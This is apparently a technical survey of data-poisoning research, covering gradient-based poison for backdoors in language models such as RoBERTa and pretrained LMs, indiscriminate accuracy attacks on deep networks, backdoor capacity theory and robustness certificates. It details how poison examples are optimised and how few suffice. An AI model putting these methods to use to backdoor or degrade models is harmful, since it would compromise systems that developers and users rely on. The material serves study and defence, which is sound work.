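An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, therefore used the gradient to choose between whole tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. Their attacker unrolls one training step and averages the gradient over several surrogates with different random seeds and stopping points. The attacker then scores each possible replacement token by the inner product of the gradient and the vector that represents the token in the model, and replaces one token at a time.

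Wallace and colleagues tried to create a backdoor triggered by a chosen phrase, using poison examples that did not contain the phrase. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 50 poison examples added to 67,439 clean ones, the model rated as positive 49% of negative sentences that contained the trigger phrase, a film title. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a second experiment, 150 poison examples in a set of about 50,000 online comments made nearly 20% of a model's statements about a certain product negative.

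Using gradients made the poison harder to find but not more effective. Poison that openly contained the film title, made without gradients, succeeded every time with the same 50 examples.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, extended gradient matching to the pretraining of language models, to help the owner of a data set detect whether someone had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and writes poison texts whose training gradient aligns with that of the secret pair. The pair never appears in the data. To make the choice of tokens differentiable, the owner gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps, and then samples tokens from them.

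Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. The models learned the secrets, and their scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. As Wallace and colleagues also found, putting the secret directly into the training data was more effective. A standard text-quality filter rejected all of the poison.

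The result was clearest for the largest model, where the probability that an unpoisoned model would reproduce the secret responses as well by chance was as low as 10⁻⁵⁵. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that larger models seem more sensitive to the poison, but two other differences could also explain the result. The largest model trained on 10 billion tokens and the others on 5 billion, so at an equal poison rate its training data contained twice as much poison. Larger models also seem to make better surrogates. For a victim with 135 million parameters, poison from surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters gave chance probabilities of about 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the poison for each victim came from a surrogate of the same size, the largest victim also received the most effective poison.

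These probabilities make the differences look larger than they are. The test used four secret responses of one token each and checked whether the token was among the model's top ten predictions. A random token from a vocabulary of 49,136 has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of being in the top ten. The three figures match one, two and three successes out of four, so the trend across surrogates comes from only two additional successes.

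### From one image to many

Flipping a network's prediction on one image in a test set of 10,000 changes its overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. In one comparison by Geiping and colleagues, accuracy was 92.25% without poison and 92.12% with it.

The attack also weakens as the number of targets grows. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded on 90% of targets when there was one, 65% with two and 36% with four. With 16 targets and 4% poison, the rate was 18%, so altering 2,000 training images produced about three errors. The targets were unrelated images, and each needed its own gradient. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they changed MetaPoison's objective to increasing overall error, which rose by only a few percentage points.

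Poisoning can damage a whole class in some settings. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) approximately solved the bilevel problem to find small changes to the training images of one CIFAR-10 class. With standard training, the poison cut a network's accuracy on that class from 93% to 0.4%. But when the victim added random noise to its training images, the same poison had almost no effect, and accuracy on the class stayed at 88%.

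## Experiments on overall accuracy: how hard deep networks are to degrade

In 2017, ten poison images in a thousand barely affected a convolutional network, and the next attacks were only slightly more effective. In 2022, Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally more robust to indiscriminate poisoning than linear models, and that convolutional networks are more robust still. Their own attack lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network for MNIST by about one percentage point. Researchers have since developed much more damaging attacks on deep networks, so at least part of that robustness was due to weak attacks.

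### Choosing the bad model first

In a model-targeted attack, the attacker first chooses the parameters that the victim should end up with, then looks for poison that makes the training gradient zero at those parameters. The parameters stay fixed during this search, so the attacker doesn't need dw*/dx_c. If the training loss is strictly convex, a zero gradient guarantees that the victim will reach the chosen parameters.

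In the ridge regression example, the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the penalty give a training gradient of 6w − 5. Suppose the attacker wants w = 0, where this gradient is −5. A poison point adds x_c(w x_c − y_c), which is −x_c y_c at w = 0, so any point with x_c y_c = −5, such as (5, −1), cancels the clean gradient. If x_c can't exceed 3 and the label must be −1, a single point can add at most 3, so the attacker needs two.

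Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used this idea against linear classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Their KKT attack starts from "decoy parameters" that make many errors on test data but fit the training data well. They also showed that an attacker needs only two distinct poison points, repeated many times, against a two-class SVM or logistic regression. The victim filtered out outliers before training, but with 3% poison, the KKT attack and two related ones still raised an SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

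The KKT attack has no guarantee of reaching its target with a given number of points. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proposed one that does converge for convex learners. Their attacker trains a model on the data so far, finds the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most, adds that example to the training set and repeats. After T poison points, the largest remaining difference in loss on any possible example is at most

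(α(T) + L(target) − L(clean model)) / (γT)

L is the total loss on the clean data, γ is a constant, and α(T) grows only as fast as log T if the learner uses an L2 penalty and a suitable loss. The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds points. It is smaller for targets that fit the clean data well, which supports choosing decoys with low training error.

Suya and colleagues also derived a minimum number of poison points for reaching any target model. If another model fits the clean data better than the target does, the poison has to make up the difference. Leaving out the penalty, the minimum is the other model's total advantage on the clean data, divided by the largest advantage that one poison point can give the target over that model. For an SVM that tells handwritten ones from sevens, trained on 13,007 clean images, their attack needed 5,458 poison points to reach about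 10% error, and the minimum for the resulting model was about 3,850. For an SVM that tells dogs from fish using features from a pretrained network, 32 points added to 1,800 clean images were enough for the same error, and the minimum was 15. Another model with 10% error might need fewer points, but the gap between the two tasks is further evidence that the data can matter more than the type of learner.

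These experiments also include a clear case of a weak attack making a convex model look immune to poisoning. On the dog and fish images, the KKT attack and the new attack both reduced the SVM's accuracy to about 72% with 169 poison points. Against logistic regression with 181 points, the new attack again reduced accuracy to about 72%, but the KKT attack left it at 99.5%, slightly higher than without poison. The KKT attack's search problem is much harder to solve for the logistic loss.

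### Attacker and learner taking turns

In 2022, Lu and colleagues modeled the poisoning of neural networks as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker first chooses the poison and the learner then trains on it. This is the usual bilevel problem, but they solved it by alternating between one step for the attacker and 20 training steps for the learner on the new poison.

The attacker's step applied the exact formula for convex learners at the network's current weights, using conjugate gradients to avoid inverting the Hessian. This gives only an approximate attack gradient, because the network has usually not reached a minimum yet.

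They also optimised the weights of a second neural network, which turns clean images and their labels into poison, instead of optimising poison points one at a time. This generator can produce thousands of poison images at once, and the computing time does not grow with their number. Attacking the convolutional network took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 for the back-gradient attack.

With 3% poison on MNIST, logistic regression lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, a three-layer network lost 1.5 and a convolutional network lost 1.1. The order reverses when the damage is measured relative to each model's original error rate, which rose by 36% for logistic regression, 77% for the three-layer network and 128% for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network lost 4.3 points and a ResNet-18 lost 5.5, and the deeper network did worse by both measures. Whether deeper networks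 were more robust thus depended on the data set and on whether the damage was measured in absolute or relative terms.

The attack was still far from the most damaging possible, even for logistic regression. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 points, more than poison made for logistic regression itself. Taking 20 attack steps for every training step also strengthened the attack, lowering the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.7 points instead of 1.5, but it required ten times as much computation.

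### Gradient Cancelling

Poisoning changed the convolutional network's weights by an amount 74% as large as the weights themselves, but its accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) compared this with editing the weights directly, which can do much more harm with a smaller change. An edit 50% as large as the weights lowered accuracy by 24.8 points for the same network, 20.0 for the three-layer network and 22.6 for logistic regression. The networks were therefore about as fragile as the linear model when an attacker could edit the weights, but it was still unclear whether poisoned data could produce such weights.

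Their attack, Gradient Cancelling, extends the KKT attack to any differentiable loss. The attacker edits a trained model's weights to get a bad target model, then changes the poison images to minimise

½ ‖g_clean + ε g_poison‖²

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients on the clean and poison data at the target weights, and ε is the number of poison images divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker keeps the labels fixed and does not retrain the victim during the search. For a deep network, a zero gradient does not guarantee that training will end at the target weights, so Lu and colleagues retrained every victim from scratch to measure the damage.

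The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the accuracy loss in the target model, the model the attacker was trying to reproduce. At 100%, the training set has as many poison images as clean ones. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient Cancelling, 3% | Gradient Cancelling, 10% | Gradient Cancelling, 100% | Target |
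|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

Gradient Cancelling did 2.5 to 9 times as much damage as the 2022 attack at the same amount of poison. The attacker chose a much worse target for logistic regression, with a weight edit of 100% instead of 50%, which may be why it appears to be by far the most vulnerable model. At 3% poison, the three MNIST models lost 30% to 39% as much accuracy as their targets had, while the ResNets lost 53% and 63% as much. The convolutional network also lost more than the simpler three-layer network at every amount of poison.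 These results give no evidence that greater depth protects a network.

### Which parameters poison can reach

Lu and colleagues also asked how much poison an attacker needs to make a given set of weights optimal. The average gradients have to satisfy g_clean + ε g_poison = 0. Taking the inner product with the target weights w turns this into a condition on single numbers:

⟨w, g_clean⟩ + ε ⟨w, g_poison⟩ = 0

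The first term is positive if training on the clean data would shrink the weights, as it would for a model that is confidently wrong. The poison then has to make its own term negative. In logistic regression, a poison point with t = y⟨w, x⟩ contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ). This is close to zero for points near the boundary, where t is small, and also for points the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, where eᵗ is huge. The lowest possible value is about −0.28, at t ≈ 1.28. However extreme its features, one point cannot contribute more, so the attacker needs

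ε ≥ τ = ⟨w, g_clean⟩ / 0.28

With two classes and no limits on the features, this amount is also enough. On a small artificial data set, the attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% once ε reached the threshold. Linear regression has no such threshold because a single point's contribution is unlimited. In the ridge example, one extreme enough point could cancel the gradient of any number of clean points.

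For neural networks, the same argument applied to the last layer gives an amount of poison that is necessary but may not be sufficient. As ratios of poison to clean data, the thresholds for the targets in the table are 1.15 for logistic regression, 2.48 for the three-layer network, 0.98 for the convolutional network, 1.29 for ResNet-18 and 1.08 for ResNet-34. Reaching any of these targets exactly would therefore take roughly as much poison as clean data, or more. These figures use the two-class formula, which predicted the results better. The minimum that Lu and colleagues could prove is about four times lower with ten classes and eleven times lower with 200.

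A high threshold does not make a network safe, since an attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching the target. ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points of accuracy at 3% poison, although its target had a threshold of 129%. The threshold can also differ between models that make identical predictions. In an example with three training points, doubling the weights of the trained logistic regression changes none of its predictions, but producing the doubled weights would take poison equal to 67% of the clean data.

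Attackers can exploit this by aiming for a less confident model. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights, the accuracy loss at 3% poison rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 12.0 for the convolutional network, and the thresholds fell by about half. The original attack had therefore missed much of the possible damage because its target was too confident.

Some of the measured damage, however, came from poison images with pixel values outside the normal range, which the attack allowed. Clipping the poison to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy loss at 3% poison from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. Lu and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST, so their figures for the ResNets may overstate the damage that valid images can do.

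### Exact gradients for long training runs

Gradient Cancelling does not account for how training produces the victim's final weights. Engstrom and colleagues instead differentiated through the entire training run, as the unrolled attacks of 2017 did, but for much larger models.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves memory by organising the few training states it stores, called checkpoints, as a tree and repeating parts of the training to recover the rest. Take a run of 4,096 steps and a branching factor k of 8:

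1. REPLAY runs the training once and saves eight states, 512 steps apart.
2. It repeats the last 512 steps and saves eight states, 64 steps apart.
3. It repeats the last 64 of those steps, saving states eight steps apart, and then the last eight, saving every state.
4. It runs the backward pass through these eight steps, deletes their states and goes back to the previous eight.

Whenever REPLAY finishes a segment, it returns to the previous checkpoint and subdivides the segment that starts there in the same way. It stores at most 32 states at a time, eight for each of the four levels of the tree, instead of 4,096. In general, for a run of T steps, REPLAY needs memory for O(k log_k T) states and repeats the training run about log_k T times. A larger k requires more memory but less repetition.

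The repeated steps have to reproduce the original states, so the attacker fixes the order of the data, the random augmentations and every other source of randomness. The gradient is then exact, apart from rounding. Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to two billion parameters. The method still requires much more computation than ordinary training, because differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as a normal backward pass.

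### Why exact gradients were not enough

REPLAY's gradients for a standard training procedure were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. The calculation was correct, but the final loss was too jagged, as Maclaurin and colleagues had already found for small networks at high learning rates.

The function f(z) = z + 0.01 sin(1000z) shows the problem in one dimension. It rises steadily apart from tiny ripples, so an attacker who wants to increase it should increase z. But its exact derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000z), swings between −9 and 11, so following it would often move the attacker in the wrong direction.

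Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training procedures without such ripples, which they call metasmooth. To measure this, they train a model three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, averages the results and gives more weight to parameters that moved further.

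They tested many variants of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Standard training was not metasmooth, but a few changes helped consistently:

- making the network wider,
- placing batch normalisation before the non-linear functions instead of after them, and
- scaling down the network's final output.

The final version also replaced max pooling, which takes the largest value in a patch of the image and so has kinks, with average pooling, which takes the mean. The smoothest variants were nearly as accurate as the best ones. The score also predicted well how far an attacker could raise the validation loss by following the gradient.

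The effect of width complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. This effect is consistent with Bae and colleagues' finding that straight-line extrapolation from a trained network is more accurate when the network is wide. If gradients are more useful in wide networks, a gradient-based attack will come closer to the worst possible poison in a wide network than in a narrow one. The wide network could then look more vulnerable even if the worst poison would harm both equally.

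### The CIFAR-10 result

In the test with 1,000 poisoned images among 40,000, the attacker measured the damage on 10,000 others. At each step, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new ResNet-9 from random weights on reshuffled data, so the poison could not depend on one set of starting weights. They then computed the attack gradient with REPLAY and moved the poison a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. They changed the labels as well as the pixels, but kept every pixel within the valid range.

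Poisoning reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, almost tripling the number of errors. This left the deeper network less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean data, which reaches 83%.

Gradient Cancelling was the earlier attack that lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same test. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to their requirement that the poison consist of valid images, but that may not fully explain it. On MNIST, clipping the poison reduced the damage by about half, whereas here the drop in accuracy was less than a tenth of the 13.7 points reported for ResNet-18. The two studies also used different networks and training procedures, and the published version of Gradient Cancelling changes only the images, not their labels. The gap between one point and 14 may therefore be partly due to Gradient Cancelling performing below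 its best as a baseline.

A real attacker cannot make the victim use a metasmooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues needed the metasmooth version of the network to find the poison, so they also tested the finished poison by adding it to the training data of a standard version. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop about 70% as large as the one in the metasmooth network. An attacker who could optimise the poison directly against the standard network might do more damage.

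### Poison that changes at every step

All of these attackers must choose their poison before training begins. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who sees the current weights and adds new poison to every batch. They started from attacks on distributed training, where many computers send gradients to a central server and a malicious computer can send any gradient. Such attacks can easily ruin a network. A poisoner has less freedom, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, while the gradient has one entry for every weight.

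Their attacker computes a malicious gradient, then optimises a few images until their training gradient resembles it. The most effective version computes the malicious gradient by shifting the average honest gradient by a multiple of its standard deviation in each coordinate. With plain stochastic gradient descent, valid images and 1% poison, training broke down in three of four runs and accuracy fell to roughly chance. Stopping early and keeping the best earlier model limited the damage.

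The same attack mostly failed against Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step based on the recent size of its gradients. The small convolutional network's best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3% with 1% poison, and to 62.1% with 20%. The poison mainly slowed training. With 20% poison, the network needed 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy. Vision transformers trained with an Adam-like optimiser were also vulnerable, but only at higher poison rates.

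Bouaziz and colleagues show that a small share of valid images can severely disrupt a neural network's training, but their attacker must watch the model's weights and supply new data at every step, which few attackers can do. The choice of optimiser affected the results more than the network's size did. The models attacked in the metagradient experiment used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the 14-point loss in accuracy may not carry over to models trained with Adam.

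### How much resilience is left

In the CIFAR-10 test, at least 13 points of the network's apparent resilience came from weak optimisation. The figure could be higher, since the stronger attack gives only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

The ResNet-9's loss of 14 points is in the same range as the losses of the SVMs for film reviews and spam, although SVMs that distinguish ones from sevens are harder to degrade. The tasks and the limits on the poison differ too much to rank the models by vulnerability, and Engstrom and colleagues did not attack a linear model on CIFAR-10. But deep networks were treated as a separate, safer class because attacks on them had achieved almost nothing, and the 14-point loss removes that reason.

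Deep networks seem to resist crude poison. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled MNIST images as there were clean ones, the three-layer network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and the convolutional network lost 0.07. Logistic regression lost 1.5 points with only 3% poison of the same kind. An attacker who cannot optimise the poison will therefore find a deep network much harder to degrade than logistic regression.

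Optimising the poison takes a lot of knowledge and computation. The attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment knew the training images and the training procedure, and retrained the network for every step of the attack. Nobody could repeat the training run that often for a model that costs millions to train, and poison optimised on a smaller surrogate might not transfer. This expense may be the main thing protecting large language models from this kind of attack. Experiments on these models mostly concern backdoors and measure ordinary performance only as a side effect, so they don't show whether the models would also resist well-optimised indiscriminate poison.

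## Theory and measurements of model capacity

Deep networks usually have far more capacity than their task needs. Zhao and colleagues argue that these networks can memorise poisoned examples without changing their other predictions. If so, spare capacity should protect them from indiscriminate attacks but expose them to backdoors. This is only an argument so far, and the evidence is stronger for the backdoor risk than for the protection.

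### When a backdoor is possible

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalized backdoor attacks for tasks with two classes. They assume that the learner picks a classifier from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers, and that one member of the family, h*, labels every input correctly. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change their true class, gives them the other label and puts them in the training set.

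The memorisation capacity of the family is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, whichever label we choose for each set, some classifier in the family

- gives every input in each set the chosen label, and
- agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

The sets can therefore contain only inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data. The capacity is the number of extra rules the family can hold on top of the correct classifier. It is at most the VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way.

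In a simple example, inputs have two features, and x₂ is always 0 in ordinary data, like a corner pixel that is always black. The class is the sign of x₁, which lies between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is correct on ordinary data for any positive w₁ and any w₂. The attacker uses x₂ = 1 as the trigger and gives negative examples with the trigger a positive label. With weights (1, 4), the classifier still labels ordinary inputs correctly, and it labels every triggered input positive because the score is at least −3 + 4 = 1.

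Memorisation capacity depends on the data as well as the model. If inputs have d features but ordinary data lie in a subspace of s dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know which directions the data leave unused. But if the data fill a region around the origin in all d dimensions, the same classifiers have zero capacity, because any change to the weights would misclassify some ordinary inputs.

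Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the family can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs, and impossible if it can memorise none. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for one backdoor is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where V is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear. In the example, clean inputs place no condition on w₂, so adding more of them cannot remove the backdoor. The poisoned examples do have to cover the range of x₁. If the only one is at x₁ = −1, the learner may choose the weights (1, 1.5), and the trigger fails for any x₁ below −1.5.

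The theorem thus depends on the poison count, not the poison rate, which is consistent with the pretraining experiments where 250 documents were enough at every model size. But it does not predict that larger models need fewer poisoned examples, because the number it shows to be sufficient grows with V. The number actually needed could be much smaller.

The result also assumes that the learner always reaches zero training error, which a regularised learner may not. In the example, scoring every clean input at least 1 in the right direction requires weights of length 1, but fitting the poison as well requires a length of about 4.1. A learner that limits the length to 1 must set w₂ to 0 and cannot fit the poison. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for triggers no longer than the margin, the distance between the clean data and the boundary. With enough poison, the training error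 then stays above zero, which can alert the learner.

Manoj and Blum's theory does not automatically cover neural networks. Their proof uses VC theory to show that a classifier that fits the poisoned examples will also respond to new triggered inputs. In discussing a related result, they note that such arguments cannot explain how neural networks generalise.

### Why capacity might limit general damage

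Suppose the attacker in the same example wanted general damage instead and used the same mislabelled points. The learner could fit them through w₂ without changing any ordinary prediction. A learner without access to x₂ could not fit them, and might shift its boundary to reduce their loss, causing errors on ordinary inputs.

But capacity only makes a harmless fit possible. Training may still arrive at a harmful one, and an attacker who optimises the poison searches for examples that cause this. The ResNet-9 in the metagradient attack could probably have memorised all 1,000 poisoned images, but it still lost 14 points of accuracy. A smaller network might have lost more.

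### Regularisation and indiscriminate attacks

Demontis and colleagues tested the effect of model complexity by training four types of classifier, each with weak and with strong regularisation (C = 100 and C = 0.01 for the linear SVMs). The four types were linear SVMs, SVMs with a curved boundary, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. Each classifier learned to tell handwritten eights from nines using 500 training images, to which the attacker added up to 125 poison images. The attacker knew the model and followed the exact gradient. The results cover ten random splits of the data.

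All four learners were more vulnerable when weakly regularised. With 5% poison, the difference was statistically significant for each (p ≤ 0.02). In a second task, recognising one person's face from 300 training images, the difference was significant for all but logistic regression (p = 0.10).

The likely reason is the length of the attack gradient. Moving a poison point by a small distance r raises the validation loss by at most about r times that length, and strong regularisation usually makes the gradient shorter. For an SVM, the gradient is proportional to the poison point's coefficient α_c, which cannot exceed C. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient lengths are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so we cannot use them to compare the vulnerability of an SVM with that of a neural network.

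These results go against the idea that flexibility protects a model from general damage. One possible explanation is that weaker regularisation lets each training example move a linear classifier's boundary further, without giving the classifier any new features for memorising the poison. That explanation works less well for the SVMs with curved boundaries, which can make local exceptions but were also more vulnerable when weakly regularised.

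Demontis and colleagues suggest that capacity protects some models. They tested their poison on random forests, networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a convolutional network. The forests were quite robust, and so were the neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues think these models could fit the unusual poison images without misclassifying other training images. But they had no attack designed for neural networks. They also found that poison generally transfers best when the surrogate is about as regularised as the victim, so poison from a simple linear model is a weak test of a flexible network.

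Demontis and colleagues also found that poison images needed very little change to be highly effective against weakly regularised SVMs, but needed visible changes against strongly regularised ones. This is another reason why the unchanged images in the 2017 attack on a convolutional network don't necessarily mean that the attack had stalled.

### Backdoor learning curves

For backdoors, the measurements fit the argument better. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained models to minimise

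L(D_clean, w) + β L(D_p, w) + λ‖w‖²

and increased β, the weight of the poisoned examples, from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on new triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, falls as β rises. A steep curve means that the model learns the backdoor even when the poison counts for little. For convex learners, the slope at β = 0 comes from the same inverse-Hessian formula as the exact attack gradient, so comparing settings does not require retraining on poisoned data.

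Cinà and colleagues ran this test on linear classifiers and SVMs with curved boundaries, using pairs of classes from three image collections and 1,500 training images per pair. Weaker regularisation, more poison, and larger or more visible triggers all made the curves steeper. Sufficiently flexible classifiers learned the backdoor with almost no change in their loss on clean inputs. Linear classifiers developed larger weights as they learned it, as in the two-feature example.

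Some settings gave high accuracy on clean inputs while the backdoor mostly failed, but stronger triggers left fewer such settings. Cinà and colleagues conclude that developers should regularise as strongly as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. In one sentence, however, they place the settings that resisted the backdoor among weakly regularised linear classifiers, which contradicts their other results.

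They also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, on Imagenette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet:

| Poison rate | Epochs | Backdoor success, ResNet-18 | Backdoor success, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
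| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

ResNet-50, the larger network, learned the backdoor better than ResNet-18 in all four cases, though the gap shrank from about 30 points to 6 with more poison. It also learned the clean task better, so it might learn everything faster. But with 5% poison, ResNet-18 after 50 epochs was almost as accurate on clean images as ResNet-50 after 10, yet its backdoor success was still 19 points lower. Faster learning of the main task is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison includes only two networks, which differ in their pretrained features as well as their size.

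The slope was much less useful for these networks. The formula is unstable for deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by retraining with a small β. At β = 0.01, every estimate was above 0.995 out of a maximum of 1, even for the network whose backdoor worked only 42% of the time.

### Infinitely wide networks

These experiments all measure the damage done by particular attacks. For very wide networks, researchers can instead calculate the worst case. As a network's layers widen, its training comes to resemble that of a kernel method, and the exact conditions used for SVMs apply again, although the network's own Hessian is usually singular.

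Suppose training takes a small gradient step on the example x_j. The weights move along the gradient of the network's output for x_j, which changes the output for another input x_i in proportion to

Q_ij = ⟨∇_w f(x_i), ∇_w f(x_j)⟩

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one example affects the prediction for another. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, and output uvx has the kernel (u² + v²)x_i x_j. As training moves the weights from (½, ½) to (1, 1), u² + v² rises from ½ to 2, so the kernel quadruples.

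A wider model has m such pairs of weights, with each weight starting at a random value with variance 1, and divides the sum of the pairs' outputs by √m. With m = 1,000, changing the output by 1 at x = 1 requires each weight to move by only about 0.02, because many small changes add up. The kernel then changes by roughly 0.1%. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

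With the hinge loss and an L2 penalty on the last layer, training such a network gives the same predictions as training an SVM with the kernel Q. The SVM's problem is convex, so its KKT conditions again reduce the attacker's bilevel problem to a single problem. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues used this reduction in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) to compute robustness certificates, which are proofs that no poison within a given budget can change a prediction.

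### Certificates against flipped labels

The certificate is exact if the attacker can only flip labels, as Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. For a test input t that the clean model classifies as positive, they solve

minimise Σ ỹ_i α_i Q_ti over the labels ỹ and the coefficients α,

where ỹ differs from the true labels in at most a given number of places, and α satisfies the SVM's KKT conditions for ỹ. If the minimum is positive, no allowed set of flips can change the prediction.

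The products ỹ_i α_i make this problem hard to solve directly. But each label is +1 or −1 and each α_i lies between 0 and C, so a new variable z_i can replace the product under these linear constraints:

−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i

α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i

A label of +1 forces z_i to equal α_i, and a label of −1 forces it to equal −α_i. Similar steps remove the other products without approximation, and a standard solver can then find the true minimum.

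Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. These tasks often have few labels, which keeps the calculation manageable. The table shows the share of test predictions that stay the same under the worst set of label flips, with 20 labelled training items. The first two networks are identical except that the linear one has no non-linear function between layers. The third ignores the links.

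| Data and network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, graph network | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Citations, linear graph network | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Citations, network without links | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Synthetic, graph network | 85.7% | 67.0% | 48.0% |
| Synthetic, linear graph network | 93.5% | 88.9% | 82.3% |
| Synthetic, network without links | 76.1% | 50.7% | 43.8% |

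The certificates are exact, so a weak attack cannot explain the differences. The simpler linear network was at least as robust as the non-linear one overall, though the gap between them on the citation data was small compared with the variation between runs. Sabanayagam and colleagues also compared networks with one, two and four hidden layers. In those with skip connections, more depth either made little difference or reduced robustness. This is evidence against the idea that depth protects a network from general damage, at least when the poison is flipped labels. But the ranking of designs depended on the data. On another citation data set, the most robust design was a network with skip connections, which kept 15.6 percentage points more of its predictions than the standard graph network when 5% of labels were flipped.

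The attacker's goal mattered even more. On the citation data, an attacker who could flip 4 of the 20 labels and chose the flips separately for each test item could change any prediction. But an attacker who had to choose one set of flips for the whole test set could change fewer than 60% of the predictions of the graph networks shown. Robustness to this second attacker also levelled off. For the standard graph network, a fifth flip caused no further damage, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not fully explain why.

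### Changed features and finite networks

Gosch and colleagues studied attackers who change features instead of labels, including backdoor attackers who also alter the test item. Changing features changes the kernel itself, so their certificate lets each kernel entry vary independently within a range. The allowed combinations include some that no real attacker could produce, so the certificate may fail to certify some safe predictions. A gradient-based attack showed that the certified values were close to the true ones for small changes but less so for large ones.

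The certificate also misses more for some architectures than for others. The linear graph network again appeared especially robust, but Gosch and colleagues suspect this is because their bounds are tighter for it. On synthetic data, they found that changing C barely affected accuracy but could strongly affect robustness, much as regularisation did in the backdoor learning curves.

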